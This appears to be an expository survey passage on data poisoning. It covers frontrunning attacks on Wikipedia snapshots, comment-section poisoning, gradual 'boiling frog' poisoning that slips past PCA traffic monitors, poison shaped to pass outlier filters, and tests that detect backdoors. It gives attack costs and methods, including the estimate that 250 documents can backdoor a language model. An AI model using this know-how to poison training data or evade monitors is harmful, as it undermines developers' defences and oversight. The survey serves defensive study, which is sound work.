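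The detector combined ten features. The team trained it on a sample of one month's edits by unregistered editors and tested it on the next month's. In October 2009 these editors made 1.3 million edits, of which trusted users rolled back 128,000. The detector flagged 237,000 edits, including 64,000 of the rolled-back ones, a recall of 50 per cent. The team read 1,000 of the other flagged edits and judged 30 per cent to be vandalism that had not been labelled as such. On that basis, 49 per cent of the flagged edits were vandalism and about 121,000 were false alarms.

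West and colleagues also report an accuracy of 85 per cent, but a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 86 per cent by the same count, because most edits are honest. Precision is more informative. Without the hand-checked corrections, 27 per cent of flagged edits had been rolled back, compared with 10 per cent of all edits. Metadata therefore made vandalism almost three times as easy to find. However, a developer who deleted every flagged edit would have lost slightly more good edits than bad ones. The team intended the detector to direct human reviewers to suspicious edits.

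Detectors that read the text did about as well at the time. Two reached 50 and 56 per cent precision at the same recall. A third reached 83 per cent precision at 77 per cent recall, but on only 900 examples, one-third of which were vandalism. The metadata detector processed more than 100 edits a second, compared with five for the third text detector. It still worked after Wikipedia introduced a filter for obviously offensive edits in mid-2009, though somewhat less well, so it probably caught some vandalism that the filter missed.

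West and colleagues expected metadata to be harder to fake than text, because moving to another country takes more effort than rewording a sentence. They did not test this against an attacker, and an editor can appear to be in another country by routing their connection through a server there.

### The tools Wikipedia uses now

Wikipedia's later tools also score individual edits. *ORES* (2019) describes a service that other programs can use to check whether an edit is damaging, and *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) still called it the main tool for evaluating changes. Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial data service of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, has since replaced the ORES scores in its own products with Revert Risk, a model that estimates how likely other editors are to reverse an edit.

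This service gives developers the score with each article, along with the editor's history and any restrictions on who may edit the page. In a sample record from Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 edits since 2022 changed the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The editor's comment described an attempt to simplify one cell of a table, yet the model estimated a 72 per cent risk of reversal. A developer who rejected everything above 50 per cent would have lost this apparently routine edit. The service also warns that a single revision can't establish much trust, even from the most trusted editor, and that trust grows only as other people revise the text.

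### Snapshots that keep reverted edits

Volunteers reverse most vandalism quickly. In the 2009 data, the median time before a trusted user rolled back a bad edit was about 80 seconds. A training set may still preserve the vandalism, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape the live site and instead offers periodic copies, known as snapshots or dumps. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

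Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this gap frontrunning poisoning. Split-view poisoning requires lasting control of a web address, but a frontrunning attacker needs to control an article for only a few minutes if they can predict roughly when the program will copy it. In 2022, the snapshot process was regular enough to allow such predictions.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the attack's success from past snapshots and 18 months of edits, without editing Wikipedia themselves. They identified reversals by phrases in editors' comments. Half of the reversals came within about five minutes, but 32 per cent took more than an hour, and the attack depends on these slow ones. They concluded that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles if there had been no other obstacles.

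They do not expect anyone to reach that figure. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers' network addresses, and both would hinder an attempt on every article. The estimate also assumes the best possible timing, which the team chose with hindsight. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. For example, the team was pessimistic about how precisely an attacker could time an edit and allowed only one attempt per article.

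An attacker would need to poison far less than 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. If 6.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, getting 250 poisoned articles into a single snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. Rate limits and bans would obstruct a single account making that many edits, but they would be less effective against an attacker with many accounts.

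The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Of the 35 Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have shorter and more regular snapshots. A low estimate does not show that a language is safe, because the method gives very low estimates for some small Wikipedias with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones. The same bans and limits apply in these languages, but datasets in languages other than English often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

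### Random order and waiting periods

Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker cannot predict when a given article will be copied. They estimate that vandalism takes 2.5 hours to detect on average. If the program spread its copying evenly over 24 hours, a bad edit made at an arbitrary moment would be live for only about a tenth of that time, so 89.5 per cent of articles would be copied without the bad edit.

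The remaining 10.5 per cent is not comparable with the 6.5 per cent estimated for the attack without any defence, because the first figure is a simple ratio of two durations and the second is a deliberately cautious estimate for a timed attack. The benefit of random order depends on attackers being unable to restore their edits from other accounts after each reversal.

The second remedy is a waiting period. Wikimedia would hold a copy of each article and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during the wait before publishing it. It would ignore corrections from anyone else, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove good text. Extending the period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that gets reversed from 50 to 90 per cent, leaving only a fifth as much. This is the better of the two remedies, because a day's delay hardly matters for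 a snapshot that appears once or twice a month.

The 90 per cent figure, however, excludes bad edits that nobody noticed, because the team calculated it from edits that somebody eventually reversed. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, where reversals take longer. A developer could set longer waits for such articles. Wikimedia Enterprise's data can help identify them because it includes the number of people watching a page, which was 527 for the Olympics article.

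A waiting period, however long, does not help reviewers catch edits that look valid to them. An attacker might make a series of small changes that each read as normal prose but together affect what a model learns. A lobby group could add accurate but one-sided paragraphs, with references, to hundreds of articles. Reviewers would have little reason to reverse either kind of edit.

Revert Risk has the same limitation, since it predicts what reviewers will do. A careful attacker may also be able to test edits on such a model before making them. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a vandalism detector for Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, warns that its public code and data could help people design edits that evade detection.

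### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, though apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and retiring the old system.

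The new system collects edits as they happen. It then compares its records with Wikipedia's database every day for recent edits and every month for the full history, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions*. This comparison finds missing or incorrectly copied edits, but it would not detect a poisoned edit that the system copied correctly.

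Each new export also comes with cryptographic hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. The hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the file when the system computes them.

In January 2026 Wikimedia released the new exports to the public and cut the schedule from two snapshots a month to one. This gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a bad edit that gets through now stays in the latest snapshot for longer. The old system remains in partial use. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) states that there is no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles, which is convenient for training because it leaves out discussion pages and old versions.

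None of these task entries mentions a random order or a waiting period. The estimates by Carlini and colleagues are for the system as it was in 2022, and no estimate for the new one seems to have been published.

Developers can impose a waiting period themselves. The new exports include the full history of each article, so a developer could take the most recent version that stayed live for at least a day instead of whichever version was live when the snapshot was taken. For an article about a current event, which people may edit every few minutes, this could mean using a version from before the event.

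### Strangers' text on other websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, according to Graf and colleagues. This share understates its influence, because some developers include Wikipedia several times. Outsiders can also add text to many other websites, most obviously in comment sections.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this text would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of a sample of web pages, then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages. About 72 per cent of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

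At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, roughly 50 times the 3,800 Wikipedia edits. Automated commenting makes this feasible, and the attacker would not have to time the comments. A developer would also find it harder to impose a waiting period, because few comment sections publish a record of what moderators have removed.

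## Network monitors whose baseline was shifted week by week

Few websites have a history that a developer can check, but network operators have a traffic history for every link. They detect attacks by comparing current traffic with a baseline, which they regularly update with recent traffic. Some of that recent traffic may come from an attacker, who could use it to shift the baseline. A developer who updates a supplier's baseline with that supplier's latest deliveries takes the same risk.

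Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested how much an attacker could gain from these updates. They used traffic records from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. The records contain 54 measurements, covering the links between sites and the traffic entering and leaving each site, taken every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

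### How the monitor learned normal traffic

The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns along which data varies most. Suppose two links each normally carry about 100 units of traffic at night and 200 at midday. A reading of 200 on one link and 100 on the other is unusual, although each figure is normal on its own. PCA captures the pattern that traffic on the two links rises and falls together, and the monitor measures how far a new reading departs from that pattern.

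With 54 figures the monitor works as follows:

1. Subtract each figure's average over the training week.
2. Find the four patterns that account for most of the remaining variation.
3. For each new set of measurements, subtract the averages and whatever the four patterns explain. What is left is the residual.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold.

The attacker in these tests wants to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. They control one site where traffic enters the network, and for the week before the flood, they add junk traffic to the route it will take. PCA finds the patterns with the most variation, so if traffic on this route varies enough, the monitor's model of normal traffic will include that variation. The flood then leaves a smaller residual.

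### One week of junk traffic

After training on clean data, the monitor missed 4 per cent of simulated floods. When the attacker raised average traffic on the route's links by 4 per cent, the miss rate doubled. With a 10 per cent increase, it rose to 24 per cent. Letting the monitor learn more than four patterns did not help.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports a fuller version of the test, which simulated a flood on each of 144 routes at each of the week's 2,016 time steps, about 290,000 floods in all.

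| What the attacker could see | Extra traffic | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | None | 3.67% |
| Traffic on one link | 10% | 28% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 30% | About 90% |

Nelson included the attacker who can see future traffic only to find the limits of the method, and no real attacker could do this. Adding 30 per cent more traffic would also probably attract attention. But even the attacker who saw only one link made the monitor miss attacks nearly eight times as often.

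The operator could not repair the damage by changing the alarm threshold. When the single-link attacker added 20 per cent more traffic, the monitor did little better than guessing, whatever the threshold.

The low starting figure may make the monitor look better than it is, because Nelson chose the two weeks of data on which it missed the fewest floods. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that the method was difficult to tune on Abilene and on a second backbone network, so many operators would probably start with a less accurate monitor.

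### Junk traffic that grew each week

A sudden 10 per cent rise might alert the operator, so a patient attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks. In these tests the monitor discarded any traffic that had set off an alarm before retraining, so its own alarms determined what it was trained on. A little junk passed in the first week and shifted the learned patterns slightly, which let more junk pass in the second. Rubinstein's team called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating up.

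Growth of 5 per cent a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading the monitor. Getting the same chance in a single week took about 18 per cent more traffic. Growth of 2 per cent a week raised the chance above 50 per cent after about ten weeks.

When the amount of junk grew slowly, the monitor discarded only about 5 per cent of it. When the amount grew by 15 per cent a week, the monitor discarded a larger share at first, but after a month the share had fallen to the same low level because the monitor had learned from the junk it had let through.

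It is less clear how much junk traffic the slow attack saves. If total traffic on the links grows by 5 per cent a week, it is about 16 per cent higher after three weeks, not much less than 18 per cent. On that reading, the attacker mainly gains by avoiding a sudden jump. However, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that slow attacks need significantly less junk traffic and only moderately more time.

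The slow attacks also ran on simulated traffic, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the monitor often performed badly even without an attack. Nelson generated artificial weeks with daily and weekly cycles but no long-term drift. These are ideal conditions for the monitor, so its failure there is a bad sign, but the exact figures may not apply to a real network.

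### A replacement that resists extreme values

The same team presented a more robust monitor a year later in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). Ordinary PCA measures variation by squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme values have a large effect. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median.

The readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker replaces the 14 with 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. An attacker has to control about half the readings to push the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold from medians.

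Nelson reports that Antidote missed about half as many floods as the original monitor at any given level of junk. It did slightly worse on clean data, but was better by the time junk had increased traffic by 5 per cent. It did better still against slow attacks. After ten weeks of growth at 1 or 2 per cent a week, the attacker's chance of success was below 20 per cent. With faster growth, misses rose for a few weeks. They then fell because Antidote discarded more of the junk as it became more extreme.

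Junk traffic added at random times worked about as well against Antidote as against the original monitor, though it had little effect on either. The attacker shifted about half the readings by the same amount, and a median cannot show which half is normal.

The comparison also favours Antidote because the strongest attack in the tests was designed to defeat ordinary PCA, and no attacker tried to adapt to Antidote. Nelson lists the worst possible attack on Antidote as an open question.

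### The same attack on a thermometer

The arithmetic is easier to follow with one source and one number. Suppose a thermometer's weekly average is 10°C in March, with a standard deviation of 1°C. The developer accepts any batch within three standard deviations of the baseline, then moves the baseline one-fifth of the way towards it:

new baseline = old baseline + (batch − old baseline) ÷ 5

An attacker who controls the thermometer reports the highest acceptable value every week.

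| Week | Baseline before | Reported value | Baseline after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 16.0 |

The baseline moves by 0.6 standard deviations a week, or six standard deviations over ten weeks, without triggering an alarm. In week 11 the developer would accept 19°C, which is nine standard deviations above the original baseline. A better measure of distance would not prevent this, because the attacker only has to stay within whatever limit the developer sets.

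A fixed baseline stops the attack at 13°C, but it also leads the developer to reject accurate readings when the temperature really changes. If spring warms the air by half a degree a week, an accurate thermometer passes 13°C in week 7, and the developer rejects everything it sends from then on. The moving baseline never falls more than 2.5°C behind this thermometer, so the developer keeps accepting its data.

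Spring warming moves the baseline by up to 0.5°C a week, and the attacker moves it by 0.6°C. Slower updates would not stop the attacker while still letting the baseline keep up with spring. If the baseline moved only one-tenth of the way toward the new data each week, the attacker could shift it by just 0.3°C a week, but the baseline would also fall so far behind the honest thermometer that the monitor would start rejecting that thermometer's data. Under this update rule, an attacker's maximum rate always equals the fastest steady drift that the baseline can follow.

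The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the recent record. For a thermometer, last year's April readings would help, as would readings from nearby thermometers that the attacker doesn't control. Neither kind of evidence helps much when a hospital buys a new scanner, because the change has no precedent and doesn't appear in data from nearby hospitals.

### When the shift has a limit

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved how far an attacker can move such a baseline. Their detector treats each record as a point and calculates the centre of the points in its memory. It accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius of the centre, then updates the centre.

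In the table, D is how far the centre has moved in the attacker's chosen direction, measured in radii. i is the number of points the attacker has sent, and n is the number of points in memory, or the starting number if the memory grows. ν is the attacker's share of new data, and α is the largest share of honest points that the detector may reject.

| Conditions | Movement of the centre |
|---|---|
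| The detector remembers everything, and all new data comes from the attacker | D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) |
| The memory has a fixed size, and all new data comes from the attacker | D = i/n |
| The memory has a fixed size, and the attacker sends a share ν | Average D = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν), which never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) |
| As in the previous row, but with false alarms limited to α | Average D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)] |

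The thermometer is an example of the second row. The centre moves one-fifth of the way towards each new point, so n = 5, and the radius is three standard deviations. Ten attack points move the centre by D = 10/5 = 2 radii, or six standard deviations. The centre can move without limit because each further attack point moves it by the same amount.

A detector that keeps all its past data is much harder to shift, since each new point counts for less than the last. With 1,000 points at the start, an attacker would need to add at least 147,000 more to move the centre five radii, compared with 5,000 for a detector that keeps a fixed number of points. But legitimate changes also count for less and less, so the baseline soon stops following them.

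Kloft and Laskov also tried different rules for choosing which old point to discard from a fixed-size memory. In their simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate when the discarded point was the one most similar to the new point, even though this rule keeps the memory varied. With complex data, the centre moved faster than under the simpler rules.

The third row has a limit because honest data pulls the centre back. Once the centre has moved D radii, each attack point pulls it forward by a fixed amount, and each honest point pulls it back by D times that amount. If ν is the attacker's share of the data, these pulls balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, which gives D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who sends 5 per cent of the data can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, however long they continue. With 20 per cent they can move it by 0.25 radii, and with 50 per cent by 1 radius.

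This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them, which leaves fewer to pull the centre back. The fourth row therefore adds a rule that the detector returns to an earlier safe state if it rejects more than a share α of honest data. With α at 0.5 per cent, the limit for an attacker with 5 per cent of the data is 0.058 radii, hardly more than before.

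Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on recorded web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. They calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation of one type calculated to need 15.2 per cent, the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

The limits help less when a developer gives each supplier its own baseline. A malicious supplier then sends all the data that updates its baseline, so ν is 1 and there is no limit on how far it can move the centre. If 200 equal suppliers shared a baseline, each supplier's ν would be 0.005 and it could hardly move the centre. But a shared baseline works only if the suppliers send similar data, and data from a children's hospital won't match data from a hospital for the elderly.

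The proof also assumes that honest data keeps the same average, although drift is the main reason to update a baseline. Under the false-alarm rule, a developer could keep some verified early batches and stop updating when the current baseline would reject them, but honest seasonal changes, such as those in spring, would also trigger the rule. The detector's radius stays fixed too. Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain in the published version that a radius that adapted to the data would give the attacker something else to poison.

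*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned records that an attacker could expect to need against each of three other detection methods. A developer could use these estimates to compare the methods before choosing one.

### Industrial plants that react to false readings

Some evidence suggests that the baselines of monitors in factories and water plants are hard to shift. Many of these monitors use an autoencoder and flag sensor readings that it reconstructs badly. In 2020 Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors were harder to poison than models in other fields, such as malware detection and image processing.

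*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), an extended study, found that poisoning could work. The attacker knows exactly how the detector works and can falsify the readings of one or more sensors. For example, the attacker might want a sensor to report that a tank is nearly empty while it is overflowing. The detector would normally flag such a reading, so the attacker changes the sensor's data gradually over several rounds of retraining.

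The attacker must get the final false reading and every poisoned reading before it past the detector, without making the retrained detector raise alarms about normal data. At each moment, the detector finds the largest reconstruction error across the sensors, and it raises an alarm only if this error stays above a threshold throughout a short window, such as ten readings. This rule reduces false alarms, but it also helps the attacker, because a single drop below the threshold during the window prevents the alarm.

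A fixed baseline is not a realistic alternative in these plants. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times in the same test plant. The plant had drifted so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data could become useless.

The team tested its attacks on artificial data, on recordings from real test plants and on a simulated chemical plant. The simulation was particularly hard to attack because, unlike a recording, a running plant reacts to false readings. If a poisoned sensor reports a low water level, the controller may open a valve, and other sensors then detect the extra water. This can expose the poison or weaken its effect, so the team had to develop a separate five-step method for the simulated plant.

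Extra sensors guard against faults, but they offer less protection against attackers than they might seem to. Sensors in one place often have the same supplier and physical security, so an attacker who can reach one can probably reach the others.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these slow attacks on newer detectors or on the baselines of training-data suppliers. Suppliers of text and pictures may be easier to imitate than a chemical plant, because no controller reacts to a false caption.

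## Spam filters and poison built to pass outlier checks

The attackers in the last section shifted a baseline until it accepted abnormal data. An attacker can also shape each poisoned item to fit the existing baseline. A common defence for data from strangers is an outlier filter, which scores each item by how unusual it looks and discards the highest-scoring ones before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested whether such filters could stop an attacker who planned for them.

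### Five ways to measure an outlier

In the main tests, the developer trained a linear classifier to sort items into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and assigns a class based on whether the total is positive or negative. For the emails, each feature was the number of times a particular word appeared, with about 5,000 words counted.

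| Filter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | How far the item lies from the average item in its class |
| Slab | The same distance, but only along the line between the averages of the two classes |
| Training loss | How badly a model trained on all the data, including the poison, fits the item |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | How much of the item the main patterns in the data leave unexplained |
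| Nearest neighbours | How far the item is from its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The SVD filter works much like the network monitor in the last section. The slab filter compares emails only along the direction that best separates spam from legitimate mail.

Each filter discarded the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each class, whether or not anything was wrong with them. This produced about 200 false alarms among the 4,137 clean emails in the Enron spam dataset.

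### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let C be the clean data, P the poisoned items and F the region that the filter accepts. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise the test error of a model trained on C and P together

subject to: P is 3 per cent of the size of C, and every item in P lies inside F

An exact solution is hard to find because the trained model and F both depend on P. F depends on it because the developer fits the filter to all the data. Koh and colleagues therefore developed three approximate methods. The fastest took 27 seconds to reach 17 per cent error on the Enron data and the slowest took nearly five hours, so the computing time would not deter many attackers.

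Items inside F can still do much harm. Suppose each email has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary email differs a little from the average on every feature, which puts it at a distance of about 10 from the centre. A poisoned email could be average on 99 features and 10 standard deviations out on the last, and the distance filter would give it an ordinary score. If the attacker added 3 per cent of such emails, the average of that feature would move by about 0.3 standard deviations. With 5,000 features, the same percentage of poisoned emails could move it by about two standard deviations.

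### Why clustered poison passes

A few items can strongly affect the nearest-neighbour, training-loss and SVD filters, and tightly clustered poison tends to pass all three. Each poisoned item has the others as close neighbours. Fitting a cluster also reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one stray item does, and the cluster is more likely to be among the main patterns that SVD finds.

The distance and slab filters rely on class averages that 3 per cent of poison can barely move, so clustering the poisoned items does not get them past these filters. The attacker has to keep the items within the filters' limits instead, which is why F appears in the optimisation problem. Koh and colleagues point out that outlier detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as natural noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned items.

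They also proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. For two common linear models, the support vector machine and logistic regression, an attacker who uses copies of just two poisoned items, one in each class, can achieve any result that many different items could. The proof assumes that F stays fixed and that, for each class, F includes every point between any two of its points. Removing exact duplicates would not reliably stop the attack, since slightly different copies have much the same effect.

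### What 3 per cent of poison achieved

The team ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error under every one. The last column gives the error under whichever filter limited the damage most.

| Dataset | Task | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 11.9% | 29.2% |
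| Dogfish | Picture of a dog or a fish | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The Enron data contained about 124 poison emails. Each filter discarded more than 200 emails, which would have been enough to remove all the poison, but most of them must have been honest mail.

The damage is large for so little poison. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so developers train the model to minimise a smoother measure of error. This measure can grow without limit when the model gets an item badly wrong, so a few extreme items can change the model a lot. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, 3 per cent of poison could add only about three percentage points of error, at least on the training data.

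The 1s and 7s were hard to attack, probably because the two classes are so distinct. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that linear models can resist this kind of poisoning without any filter if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the region open to the attacker is small. A model that had to recognise all ten digits, a harder task on similar data, was more vulnerable. Poison raised its error from 7.5 per cent to at least 13.7 per cent against the two filters with reported results.

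None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. Adding real emails with the wrong label raised the Enron error by about two percentage points, even when the developer used only the distance filter. A more sophisticated earlier attack, which the team had improved, raised the error to 10 per cent against the training-loss filter. This was three times the error on clean data, but less than half the error the new attacks caused. A developer who tests a filter only against attacks that ignore filters will therefore overestimate how well the filter works.

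### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in these tests had the clean training data, the test data and the details of the training procedure. Few real attackers would have all of this, but the team wanted to know whether a defence would hold against one who did. The attacker did not need to know which of the five filters the developer had chosen, because the poison was meant to pass all of them.

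The training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage when the attacker guessed the training procedure wrongly, either because the developer used a different measure of error or because the developer trained with a single quick pass through the data. The other filters did no better than when the attacker guessed correctly. With the distance filter, stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from relying on large weights, generally increased the error because the model had more trouble fitting the clean and poisoned data at the same time.

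A person might also have spotted the poison. The filters checked only word counts, and counts that pass may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. The poisoned items could have labels that a reader would reject, too. So the attack mainly threatens developers who receive too much data to read.

### Later tests on other models

Koh and colleagues studied linear models, for which training reliably finds the best weights. They left open whether the same attacks would work on neural networks, where the result can depend on the random starting point. An attacker who controls one small account may also be unable to supply 3 per cent of the data.

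Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, extended the idea to models that predict a number, such as a house price or a loan's interest rate. Their attacker does not know which defence the developer uses and instead balances two goals:

attack score = α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

With α at 1, the attack aims only for damage. Lower values keep the poison closer to the clean data, which makes each item less harmful but harder to find. With α at 0.1, most of the filters left linear models less accurate than no filter. In one artificial example, a filter called TRIM, which keeps the records that the model fits best, rejected several genuine records and none of the poisoned ones. Filters often made neural networks worse too.

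The team's own defence, BayesClean, rejects records that fall outside a band around the model's prediction. The band widens as the model becomes less certain. BayesClean did better than most other filters when more than 20 to 30 per cent of the data was poisoned. Unlike many other methods, it does not require the developer to guess that share in advance.

For neural networks, a better measure may be the gradient, which is the change that a training example would make to the network's weights. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen picture. In their example of a network trained from scratch, only about 8 per cent of the poisoned pictures were responsible for the attack's success. These pictures had isolated gradients but not the highest training loss, so a loss filter mostly removed clean pictures.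 Dropping pictures with isolated gradients during training greatly reduced the success of several existing attacks.

Attackers may learn to evade this measure as well. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks have repeatedly reduced the differences detectors rely on without becoming less effective. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of malware detectors, removing the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class gave limited protection. The poisoned files were valid programs that closely resembled normal ones in the features the detectors used.

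### Whether the source would have given the poison away

None of the five filters used information about who sent an item. Koh and colleagues mention earlier work that filtered data by time of arrival, on the theory that an attack will appear only in short periods. They did not test this or any grouping by source, but their Enron figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose all 124 poisoned emails came from one account. IBM's test trains a model with and without each source's data. Leaving out that account would cut the error from about 24 per cent to about 3 per cent, so the account would be easy to find even though each of its emails had passed the outlier filter. A developer might also notice that the account kept sending near-copies of the same two messages.

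Now suppose the attacker used 124 accounts and sent one email from each. Removing one account would reduce the error rate by about 0.17 percentage points on average, or fewer than two of the 1,035 test emails. That difference is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Grouping by source would therefore have exposed this poison only if the attacker had few accounts.

### A guarantee of detection and its conditions

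Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that a backdoor attack which works well enough must leave statistical evidence. Their test compares a dataset known to be clean with one that may be poisoned. It works as follows:

1. Train one model on each dataset.
2. For a given picture, use each model to score how plausible every possible label is. The score is the share of comparison examples that fit their own labels no better than the picture fits this one.
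3. For each label, take the lower of the two scores.
4. Flag the picture if none of these lower scores exceeds a threshold ε, such as 0.05.

In this invented example, an attacker has taught the second model to read any stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit.

| Picture | Label | Score from clean data | Score from suspect data | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with sticker | Stop | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
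| Stop sign with sticker | Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary stop sign | Stop | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary stop sign | Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The test flags the picture with the sticker because no label is plausible under both models. The ordinary sign passes because "stop" is plausible under both.

The proof assumes that the clean data is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the records is equally probable. If two such datasets are independent, they share a plausible label with probability at least (1 − ε)², or about 90 per cent when ε is 0.05. An effective attack pushes the probability below that level. The proof holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it guarantees only that detection is better than guessing, not that every poisoned item will be found.

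The guarantee also depends heavily on the definition of "effective." An attack counts as effective on a picture only if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean data and the only plausible label under the poisoned data. The two sets of plausible labels then cannot overlap, and the test checks for this lack of overlap. An attack that succeeds by a narrower margin may fall outside the guarantee.

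Esfandiari and colleagues tried the method on two image collections, using a small patch as the trigger. The table gives results for ε = 0.05.

| Pictures | Share poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned pictures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
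| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test worked well against strong attacks, with few false alarms. But in the fourth row, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time and the test missed more than a quarter of the poisoned pictures. The shares in the second column may understate how much of the data was poisoned, because the team chose a new random set of pictures to poison in each of 100 or 200 passes through the data.

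The guarantee covers attacks that alter existing items and use a trigger, so it is consistent with the spam results, in which Koh and colleagues added new items to make the model worse in general. It also does not limit false alarms. If an honest supplier's data drifts, a model trained on the new data may disagree with one trained on the old, and the test could wrongly flag the change as poison.

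The greatest practical difficulty is that the method needs a clean dataset. In these experiments it was a complete copy of the suspect data without the poison, and a developer who had that could train on it instead. The method makes more sense when a supplier's early deliveries have been verified but its later ones are in doubt. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs, and even a small error in that data could matter. *SAGE* cites an evaluation of five other defences that rely on verified examples. Their performance collapsed when an attacker poisoned less than 1 per cent of those examples.

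## Language models and poison too scarce to shift a batch

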